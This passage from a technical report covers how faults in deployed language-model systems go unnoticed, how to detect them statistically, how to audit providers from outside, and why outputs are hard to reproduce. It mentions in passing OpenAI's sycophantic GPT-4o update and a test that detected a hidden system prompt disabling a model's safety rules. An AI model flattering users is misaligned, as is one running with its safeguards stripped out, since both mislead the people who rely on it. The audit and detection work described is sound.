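They also added no new human writing, so their loop was more closed than the real web. But AI-written pages are already common among the sources that assistants use. In the paper's sample of pages cited by ChatGPT, a detector classed 42.7% as wholly or partly AI-generated in June 2026, up from 38.9% in January. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), a theoretical paper on training, concludes that models can still keep improving amid AI-made text as long as enough good original material keeps arriving. New independent sources would probably slow a retrieval loop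 too, but neither paper tests this.

People also reuse outputs. In *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (2026), the law professor Haber argues that AI errors gain authority as professionals copy them into court filings, reports and medical records. If lawyers at different firms get the same invented precedent from the same model, their separate citations can look like independent confirmation. Haber cites a database that listed 979 court cases involving AI-generated citations by March 2026. Somebody caught the problem in each of those cases, and Haber concedes that undetected spread is hard to prove. The count is strong evidence that invented citations get into filings, but much weaker evidence that later documents build on them.

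### Auditing the chain

Auditors usually test either the model alone or the finished product from the outside. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), argue that auditors should also examine the cascade, meaning how each component's output affects the components after it. In their example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a remark about a stressful moment leads to a formal report. Each component might pass its own test, and a test of the whole product could reveal the bad result without locating its cause.

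An audit of the chain would have to follow data from one component to the next, record how each one changed it, and vary several components together. The number of combinations grows quickly. If each of the ten parts in the lender's path had only two versions, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations to test. Testing every pair of parts is more manageable, at 45 pairs with four combinations each, but it could miss a fault that occurs only when three parts interact. When agents choose their tools as they work, the list of components is also unpredictable.

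Access is another obstacle, because each organisation generally sees only the components it manages. The lender cannot inspect its provider's routing, and the provider does not know what is in the lender's policy documents. Full disclosure could also help attackers, for instance by revealing the wording of safety instructions, so Neumann and Singh suggest controlled disclosure. They propose research directions but do not test an audit method. Grok's July fault supports their argument, though, since the old instructions did the most harm when combined with the extremist threads the bot was answering.

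### Why the source is hard to find

When a settings change causes a fault, investigators can look for whatever changed just before the first bad answer. Even the unauthorised Grok edit in May altered a prompt that xAI controlled, and Amazon's intruder left an entry in the code's public history. When the fault comes from a web page or an old output, every setting may be as the responsible people approved it, so there is no change to find. The text may belong to someone else, who can edit or delete it. Searching for its wording may also fail, because a model may have paraphrased it.

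*MemGuard* traces a false answer by checking the stored memory, then the retrieved text, and attributes the error to the model's own generation if neither explains it. This requires the memory and the text as they were when the model answered. If a page has since changed and the deployer did not save the retrieved text with the answer, an error that came from the page will look like the model's own. The lender's team could rerun the March application in June, retrieve the corrected version of a policy document, get "refer" every time and wrongly rule out the document that had caused the mistake.

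## Why can a faulty configuration run for weeks unnoticed?

At 17:23 UTC on 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models began returning errors. The company posted its first public notice six minutes later, and the errors stopped within two hours, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). Software can count failed requests, but when a model with a faulty configuration still returns fluent answers, no requests fail, and the problem goes unnoticed until someone sees that the answers have become worse.

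A fault can go unnoticed for weeks even when it began with a change to a company's own settings or software. Anthropic has published detailed reports on two such episodes, in September 2025 and April 2026.

### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that overlapped in time. On 5 August 2025, the company's routing software began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version that could read a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

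The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong kind of server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some people therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted. Among customers who reached Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud, the share never exceeded 0.18%. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to its own platforms and Google's cloud by 16 September.

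The stray characters came from a separate fault, a misconfiguration that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the answer, so a few people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

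The compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, had a bug that an earlier workaround had hidden. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, because steps of the calculation used different numerical precision and gave different results for which token was most likely. They added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code, fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. That method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

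Engineers struggled to diagnose this bug because its behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. They confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code there on 4 September. They also rolled back the code for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that fitted the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they never reproduced the bug there. Anthropic then switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

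Some later accounts merge the last two faults. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) attributes the Thai and Chinese characters to a bug that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. In Anthropic's account, those characters came from the misconfiguration, which promoted unlikely tokens, while the compiler bug removed likely ones and affected a different set of models. A company that had used Haiku 3.5 and confused the two faults might search its records for stray characters, find none, and wrongly conclude that the compiler bug had not affected its answers.

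Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to any single cause.

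Anthropic's tests also missed the faults. Before a release, the company runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers check some answers by hand, and tries the change on a small group. The benchmarks did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and a test that scores only the final result does not count mistakes corrected along the way. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback, so they often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault.

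### Three changes in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers faults in the software around the model. The faults affected Claude Code and two related products, but not companies that called the models directly through the API.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and Anthropic explained the change to users in a message inside the product. The setting worked as intended, but the staff had misjudged how much the loss of quality would matter. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people left it at the default,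 and the company restored high effort on 7 April, after nearly five weeks.

The caching bug was an ordinary programming error. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic changed the software to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, because processing a long history again is slow and expensive. Instead, the software deleted it on every later turn of the session. Claude continued with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also made the system process text it would otherwise have stored, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

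This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product every day. It appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, which few tests recreate. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on the company's internal servers, and the other, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed it on 10 April. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

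On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor, and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to shorten its responses. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

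The evidence that the length limit caused harm is weaker than the evidence that the caching bug did. Anthropic published neither the size of that evaluation nor its margin of error, and in a broad set of tests, one may show a drop by chance. The drop appeared for both models, which makes chance less likely. Anthropic also says the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes.

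Outsiders had noticed the decline well before the report. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had shifted from reading code first to editing it first, and reasoned less, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. Laurenzo could do this because the files recorded what the model did at each step. The pattern fits Anthropic's explanation, though the company has not confirmed every claim in the analysis. InfoQ also cites a user who reported that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user quoted the words "short and concise", which differ from the line Anthropic published, so the user may have found another instruction.

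### How many answers it takes

A simple calculation shows why a fault in a small share of answers can stay hidden. Suppose that the lender's loan officers complain about 1% of normal recommendations and 25% of faulty ones. If a fault affects 0.8% of applications, the overall complaint rate rises from 1% to 0.992 × 1% + 0.008 × 25%, or about 1.19%. To tell two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart, the lender needs roughly

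*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

applications in each group, one from before the fault and one from after it. The 1.96 means that the lender accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives it an 80% chance of detecting a real rise.

| Share of applications affected | Complaint rate | Applications needed per group | Time for the lender to process one group |
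|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 1.19% | About 46,000 | 11.5 working days |
| 4% | 1.96% | About 2,500 | 6 hours |
| 16% | 4.84% | About 300 | 45 minutes |
| 100% | 25% | About 30 | 4 minutes |

A share 20 times smaller therefore takes about 150 times as many applications to detect. For most of the time Anthropic's misrouting went unnoticed, it affected a much smaller share of requests than at its peak. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe the 2025 bugs as undetected for weeks despite affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at peak, but that peak lasted an hour and came 26 days after the misrouting began. Anthropic corrected the routing four days later.

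A large provider handles 46,000 requests very quickly, so it usually has enough data, but it lacks a fair comparison because complaint rates also change for other reasons. They move when a new model comes out, when different people start using a product, or when an online discussion prompts users to report old annoyances. If such things regularly move the rate by 0.2 percentage points, they will hide a fault that adds 0.19 points, however many requests the provider counts. Overlapping faults cause a similar problem, because requests from before one fault began may already show the effects of another.

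Splitting the data by cause helps far more than collecting more of it. If the provider knows which server handled each request, it can compare complaint rates for the misconfigured servers and the others. Those rates are 25% and 1%, as in the last row of the table, so a few dozen requests are enough to detect the difference, although the formula is only approximate for such small groups. Finding the right split is hard because someone has to suspect the routing before comparing servers.

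All of this assumes that people complain. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who points out that programmers notice a drop in quality when they work with the model directly, but in an automated process it may surface only several tasks later. The lender's applicants are also pleased when they wrongly get "proceed". The complaint in June came three months after the recommendation.

### Tests that can see a small drop

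Instead of waiting for complaints, a deployer can test each configuration on questions with known answers, but small drops are hard to detect this way too. If the old configuration gets 70% right and the new one 67%, the formula above gives about 3,750 questions for each configuration, assuming that each answers a different set. Many benchmarks are much smaller. HumanEval, a programming test, has 164 problems.

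Giving both configurations the same questions usually reduces the number a great deal. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better, so only the ones on which they differ count. If they differ on a share *d* of the questions and the gap between their scores is *δ*, the number needed is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*².

Suppose the new configuration gets 6.5% of all the questions wrong that the old one got right, and 3.5% right that the old one got wrong, so *d* is 10% and *δ* is 3%. The lender then needs about 860 questions instead of 3,750. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing programming assistants, recommends McNemar's test, which uses only these changed answers. The reduction depends on the two configurations making many of the same mistakes, as two versions of one prompt on the same model usually do.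 If their mistakes were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong on 43% of the questions, and pairing would not reduce the number of questions needed.

Asking each question several times also helps, because sampling can make an answer right on one run and wrong on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that this randomness typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, averaging repeated answers cuts the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4% to between 1% and 2%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites Miller's example, in which more answers per question reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

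Repeated answers to one question are not independent evidence. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library for model evaluations, points out that software treating them as independent will report too small a margin of error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a team needs four times as many questions to get the precision it thinks it has.

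### Rollouts, production tests and ablation

After the April incident, Anthropic promised that when a change could make its models less capable, it would start with part of the traffic (a gradual rollout) and wait before releasing the change more widely (a soak period). A gradual rollout lets the deployer compare the old and new configurations over the same days, so anything else that changes the complaint rate should affect both.

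Gradual rollout works well against faults that affect many answers. If the lender sends 5% of its applications, or 200 a day, through a new prompt, and a fault affects 16% of them, the lender can expect to detect the rise in complaints after about 250 applications, a little over a day. If the fault affects only 0.8%, the lender needs about 26,000 applications, which would take 130 working days, longer than any company would wait. For rare faults, the main benefit of a small rollout is that fewer people are exposed to the fault before the rollout ends.

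A gradual rollout can miss a fault if it measures the wrong thing, as OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic GPT-4o update did. It also checks only one change at a time, so it can miss a fault that a later change makes worse. Anthropic already used small test groups in 2025, but its misrouting of requests became serious only when a later, routine load-balancing change sent more traffic to the wrong servers.

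Continuous tests on the live system can catch that kind of interaction because they keep running after the release. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and named the load-balancing error as the sort of fault they should catch. How well this works depends on whether the test requests take the same path as real ones. With 0.8% of traffic misrouted, a batch of 500 independent test requests would include about four that went to the wrong servers. With sticky routing, a test program that started on a correct server might stay there and never encounter the fault. Single-question tests would never trigger the caching bug, which occurred only when a conversation resumed after an hour's pause.

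Staff can also test the live system, but only if they use the same version as customers. Anthropic's employees often ran builds of Claude Code for trying out new features. The company now says that a larger share of them will use the exact public version.

Anthropic will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, and will keep testing the effect of removing individual lines (ablation). xAI used ablation in July 2025 to find which instructions had caused Grok's misbehavior. Ablation before release can reveal a harmful line that looks sensible to everyone who reads it, such as a request for shorter answers.

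Removing one line at a time means making many comparisons, some of which will show a difference by chance. With a 40-line prompt and a 5% risk of a false alarm per line, two harmless lines will, on average, look as if they matter. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence for each line. To keep the risk of any false alarm across all 40 lines to at most 5%, the lender needs about twice as many questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about which model is better hold up only after pairing the questions and correcting for the number of comparisons. The same reasoning applies to 40 versions of a prompt.

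Ablation can also miss lines that duplicate each other. If two lines both require brevity, removing either may change nothing because the other still has its effect, even though removing both would improve the answers. Testing every pair in a 40-line prompt would take 780 comparisons. It takes less work to test each new line with the rest of the prompt when someone proposes it, and to run the full ablation less often.

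### Checking a provider from outside

The lender cannot inspect its provider's servers, but it can send requests and study the answers. Researchers developed such checks largely because a company that sells access to a model has an incentive to serve a cheaper version without saying so. Quantisation, for example, saves money by storing a model's weights less precisely.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. An auditor sends the same prompts several times to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, and then measures how similar pairs of answers are by counting the positions where they match. If *S* is the average similarity, *P* the trusted copy and *Q* the provider, the distance between them is

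*S*(*P*, *P*) + *S*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2*S*(*P*, *Q*).

The test statistic is close to zero when answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected the typical quantised or watermarked model about three times in four (median power 77.4%). Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the published weights.

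A detectable difference does not necessarily mean worse output. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between this distance and differences in accuracy on programming problems. The cause may also be trivial. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to one service and detected a difference every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the detection rate fell to 21%.

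Their own test needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model, scores all 101 by how unlikely their words are under that copy, and notes where the provider's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly across many prompts. If they bunch together, the provider is serving something else. The prompts come from real conversations, so a dishonest provider cannot easily recognise the test and switch to the proper model. Zhu and colleagues also simulated providers that substituted another model for only some requests. Their test was good at detecting a hidden system prompt that disabled a model's safety rules, weaker against 4-bit quantisation, and nearly useless against 8-bit quantisation of two of the three models. The test also requires a copy of the model, so the lender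 could not use it on a model with unpublished weights.

Passing one audit is weak evidence that a service will still be configured correctly a month later. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which found 187 research papers using 17 unofficial resellers of AI models, acknowledges this limit in its own checks. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 services every hour for more than four months. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities the service reported for the most likely tokens. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. The threshold for flagging a change was strict, but without confirmation nobody can say how many of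 the 37 were real. The method also works only on services that report these probabilities, and only 23% of those they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, do so.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* gets around this by using prompts for which the two most likely tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so an answer that used to alternate between two tokens settles on one. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. The lender could similarly resubmit a fixed set of borderline applications every morning, since a small change is most likely to alter the recommendations for these.

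For newer models that no longer accept a temperature setting, the lender can compare how often each answer occurs. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to choose from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in how often they pick each option. They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official service. In tests on four current models, the method made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost less than five cents. It sometimes flagged the correct model when someone had changed its settings. That is a false alarm for an auditor looking for a swapped model, but it is useful to the lender because changed settings can also alter recommendations. However, the method cannot distinguish changed settings from a swapped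 model.

None of these checks would have helped much with the Anthropic faults that were hardest to detect. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, only about two of Miao and colleagues' 250 requests would have gone to the wrong servers. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code, so a test of the API would have missed them. With a closed model such as Claude, the trusted reference is the provider's own service at an earlier date. If the fault was already live when the auditor collected the reference answers, the auditor will mistake faulty behaviour for normal behaviour.

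A provider can make better comparisons when it owns the original model. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi K2 models, sends 4,000 requests to other companies that serve them and compares the results with those of its own API. This test, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, measures whether each vendor's model calls a tool in the same cases and whether the calls are in a valid format. On the first measure, where 100% is perfect agreement, Moonshot's own API averages only 84% against itself on the K2 0905 model because of randomness. In November 2025, Nebius scored 50.6% and Groq 69.5%. All of Groq's calls were valid, so it would have passed a test that checked only the format. Four other vendors and two widely used serving programs agreed well enough with Moonshot's API on when to call a tool, but only 72% to 76% of their calls were valid.

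Moonshot sells access to the same models, so it benefits when competitors look unreliable. But it has published the test program and half of the test requests, so anyone can repeat much of the comparison. Many of the causes it found were mundane, such as vendors running outdated software. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces some of the problems in vLLM, a program for serving models, to old versions of the template that formats conversations for the model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many odd benchmark results to incorrect decoding settings.

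One cause was that Kimi K2 expects the labels on earlier tool calls to follow a particular pattern. Moonshot's official API silently rewrote any that did not before passing them to the model, but vendors' services didn't. A vendor could therefore run exactly the published weights and still get broken tool calls. Moonshot now recommends that vendors rewrite the labels too. It has also replaced the comparison with a broader set of tests that takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, which is practical before a launch or after a major update but too slow to repeat every hour.

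## Can the same output be produced again?

When the lender's team sent the March application through the March configuration ten times, the answers varied because the software drew each token at random. The team could set the temperature to 0 or fix the seed, but on an ordinary server, neither step guarantees the same answer. The software chooses tokens using scores the model computes, and those scores can differ slightly between runs even when the model, settings and input are the same.

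### Why the order of addition matters

Computers do most of a model's arithmetic in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,238 rounds to 1,240:

(1,230 + 4) + 4 = 1,230, but 1,230 + (4 + 4) = 1,240.

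A language model adds up long lists of numbers to compute each score. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He took eight numbers that should add up to zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and got 102 different sums.

Running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip (GPU) gives exactly the same result each time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would also return the same answers twice. People often attribute varying outputs to the GPU's many cores, which finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they finish, but He points out that the operations in a model's normal run do not work this way.

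The set of requests a server is handling changes. To save time, the server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software divides up the work according to the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sum of four numbers. With one request, the GPU splits the sum between two processors and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four, both processors are already busy, so one of them adds all four numbers in sequence. The number of other users therefore changes the order of addition, though none of their text leaks into the answer.

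A computation is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result regardless of the other requests in its batch. Most standard serving software is not batch-invariant, so the lender's assistant could score the same application slightly differently at a busy time than at a quiet one.

Most of these differences are too small to change the chosen token, but one changed token can alter everything after it. Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant software, all 1,000 texts were the same.

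Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found a similar pattern when they ran requests one at a time and then again under load. The two outputs for a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs diverged quickly after the first difference because each new token depends on the earlier ones.

The wording of an output can change without changing its conclusion. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school maths problems to the model Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems (60%), but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%). Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so an accuracy test would barely have detected the difference. If load affected the lender's recommendations at the same rate, it could change about 100 a day. The real number might be lower, because a short recommendation gives the model fewer chances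 to diverge than a worked solution.

Customers of commercial services can do little about this. When a customer sets a seed, the service tries to repeat the output but does not guarantee it. According to OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, the numerical set-up of the company's servers may also change a few times a year. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed in one of its interfaces and does not offer it in another.

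Anthropic's developer reference entry *Method* warns that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0. Developers can't request that temperature with Claude Sonnet 5, because any value other than the default causes an error, according to a company notice quoted in *Add support to Claude sonnet-5 model* on a software firm's support forum.

### What the server remembers

All 4,000 of the lender's daily requests begin with the same system prompt. A server can process that text once, keep the intermediate results, and reuse them for later requests. Most serving software does this by default because it saves time and money. Engineers call it prefix caching and usually assume it doesn't affect the answer. But a server that reuses part of a prompt has fewer tokens to process at once, which can change the order in which it adds numbers, just as a different batch size can.

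*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect. In 80 episodes, an AI agent worked on tasks with simulated tools, sending about ten requests per episode. The temperature was 0, the seed was fixed, and the server handled one request at a time, so other users could not affect the results. With prefix reuse off, repeated runs matched exactly, including the probability of every token, in all ten combinations of model, numerical precision and serving software.

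With prefix reuse on, many episodes diverged from the same episodes run without it. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own hardware. Divergence is the average over ten random orders of the episodes, and the other columns come from one fixed order.

| Precision of the weights | Episodes that diverged | Tokens whose top two scores were nearly tied | Median change in the gap between the top two scores |
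|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 0.6% | 0.028 |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 0.6% | 0.16 |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 0.6% | 0.14 |

Caching disturbed the scores more when the weights were less precise. Near-ties were about equally common at every precision, so they do not explain the increase in divergence. The researchers then converted the 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit file, keeping the rounded values but running them through the 16-bit software, and divergence fell to 33.4%. The extra divergence therefore came mainly from the way llama.cpp calculates with 4-bit weights, and other serving programs may behave differently.

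In the lender's borderline case, the model gives "refer" a probability of 0.8 and "proceed" 0.2, so the gap between their scores is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. In the 4-bit runs, caching changed the chosen token in 14 of 33 cases with a gap between 0.03 and 0.1, but in only 4 of 629 with a gap between 1 and 3. At temperature 0, caching would rarely turn this "refer" directly into "proceed". But if the model writes out its reasoning first, caching could change a nearly tied token early on, and the reasoning that follows could then lead to "proceed".

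The researchers could also reproduce the cached answers once they restored the cache to the same state. They tested 100 maths problems at each of the four precisions, in three sessions. Cached runs always matched each other, as did uncached runs, but the cached and uncached answers differed on between 2 and 60 of the 100 problems. The server was deterministic, but its output depended on both the request and the cache. The cache holds what the server processed earlier, and the response shows at most how many tokens the server reused. Even if the lender stored its whole March request, it would not have everything needed to repeat the answer.

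The researchers also found that llama.cpp's erase command reported success but left the cached data in place. The program has another cache, on by default, that stores whole conversations. With this cache on, 31 of 80 episodes changed when the researchers repeated the run, compared with 1 of 80 when it was off. Turning it off made requests 5% slower on average, while turning off prefix reuse altogether made them take three times as long.

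The researchers detected no net change in accuracy. Across 1,300 comparisons on maths problems, caching changed 13 answers from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong, a difference that chance could easily produce. They note that an earlier study by Chodavarapu and Xu found a bias in one direction, but it used other models and did not check that each method reproduced its own answers. The new results are therefore more convincing, although they cover only models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card. If the results hold more widely, caching does not make the lender's recommendations worse on average, but it can still change the answer for an individual applicant.

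### Servers that repeat their answers

A server can give repeatable answers if its software always adds numbers in the same order, but this usually slows it down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test of 1,000 short requests to a smaller model, the ordinary server took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, or 61.5% longer than the ordinary server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, an open-source serving program that uses some of the same software.

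In late 2026, both SGLang and its competitor vLLM have a deterministic mode, and both leave it off by default. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, its mode also works at temperatures above 0 if each request has a seed, but one of its three most common ways of computing attention (a central step in the model) does not support prefix caching in this mode. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta and lists the models its developers have tested.

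Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether these modes work as promised. They changed the batch, split prompts in different ways and switched between cached and fresh text, then compared the model's full list of scores bit by bit. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons, and so did SGLang's with one of the two attention programs they tried. With Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, both modes failed some comparisons of every type. The test is strict, because a difference in the last digit of a score often doesn't change the chosen token. Still, anyone who needs exact repetition should test the mode with their own model before relying on it.

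Qin and colleagues also built a serving program, Vosti, with a computer-checked proof that scheduling and caching cannot change a model's scores. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. The proof covers the consistency of the scores, not their correctness. A deterministic server would repeat recommendations based on the mistyped 53% limit as reliably as correct ones.

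Researchers have also found ways to make outputs repeatable with less slowdown. SGLang's mode runs slower software for every request in a batch. Gond and colleagues showed that when one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, the server slowed from 931 to 415 tokens a second. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens the fast way and then recomputes short stretches of text in batches of a fixed size, where the order of addition is always the same. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to the last one that did and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

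When 2% of requests needed repeatable answers, LLM-42's median response time was 2.21 seconds, compared with 2.15 on the ordinary server and 4.64 in SGLang's deterministic mode. Xin and colleagues found a larger slowdown on newer software and a different version of the same GPU, where LLM-42 was at least 15% slower than their own system, Detent, even when only 2% of requests were deterministic. LLM-42 also can't share cached text between requests, so it would have to process the lender's system prompt again for each application.

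CoRun, from Zhao and colleagues, processes each prompt separately and then pads the batch with dummy entries to keep its size constant. This lets the server keep most of its ordinary fast software, and the server handled 15% to 324% more work than with batch-invariant software. Detent fixes the few choices that let the batch affect the order of addition. In tests with two models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary servers, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes. Operators have to tune Detent to their traffic, and a setting tuned for the wrong kind of traffic took up to four times as long as the right one.

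Much of this work is for training rather than audits. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another recalculates their probabilities to adjust the model. Small mismatches between the two programs can ruin training. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, the model's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 with ordinary software but kept rising with Detent. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to make deterministic serving faster, which may also help people who need to reconstruct decisions.

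These systems are guaranteed to repeat an output only within one set-up. Zhao and colleagues do not guarantee the same output across different hardware, software versions, number formats or ways of dividing a model among GPUs. To reproduce a March answer exactly in June, a server's operator needs the weights, the March software and the same type of hardware.

### Checking an answer without an exact copy

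If the old set-up is gone or the hardware differs, an exact comparison of outputs will fail even if nothing was wrong. Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR to distinguish harmless rounding differences from real faults. In this method, a verifier uses a trusted copy of the model to check whether a provider's answers fit the agreed configuration.

Token-DiFR uses the way many serving programs make their random draws. The software takes the model's score *z*ᵢ for each token, adds a random number *g*ᵢ multiplied by the temperature *T*, and picks the token with the highest total:

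*s*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ.

The random numbers depend only on the seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can generate them again. The verifier then feeds the prompt and the provider's complete answer into the trusted copy, which calculates the scores at every position in one pass. At each position, the verifier adds the random numbers to the scores and finds the token with the highest total, which is the one the provider should have chosen. The verifier then subtracts the claimed token's total from the highest total, which gives zero if the two tokens are the same.

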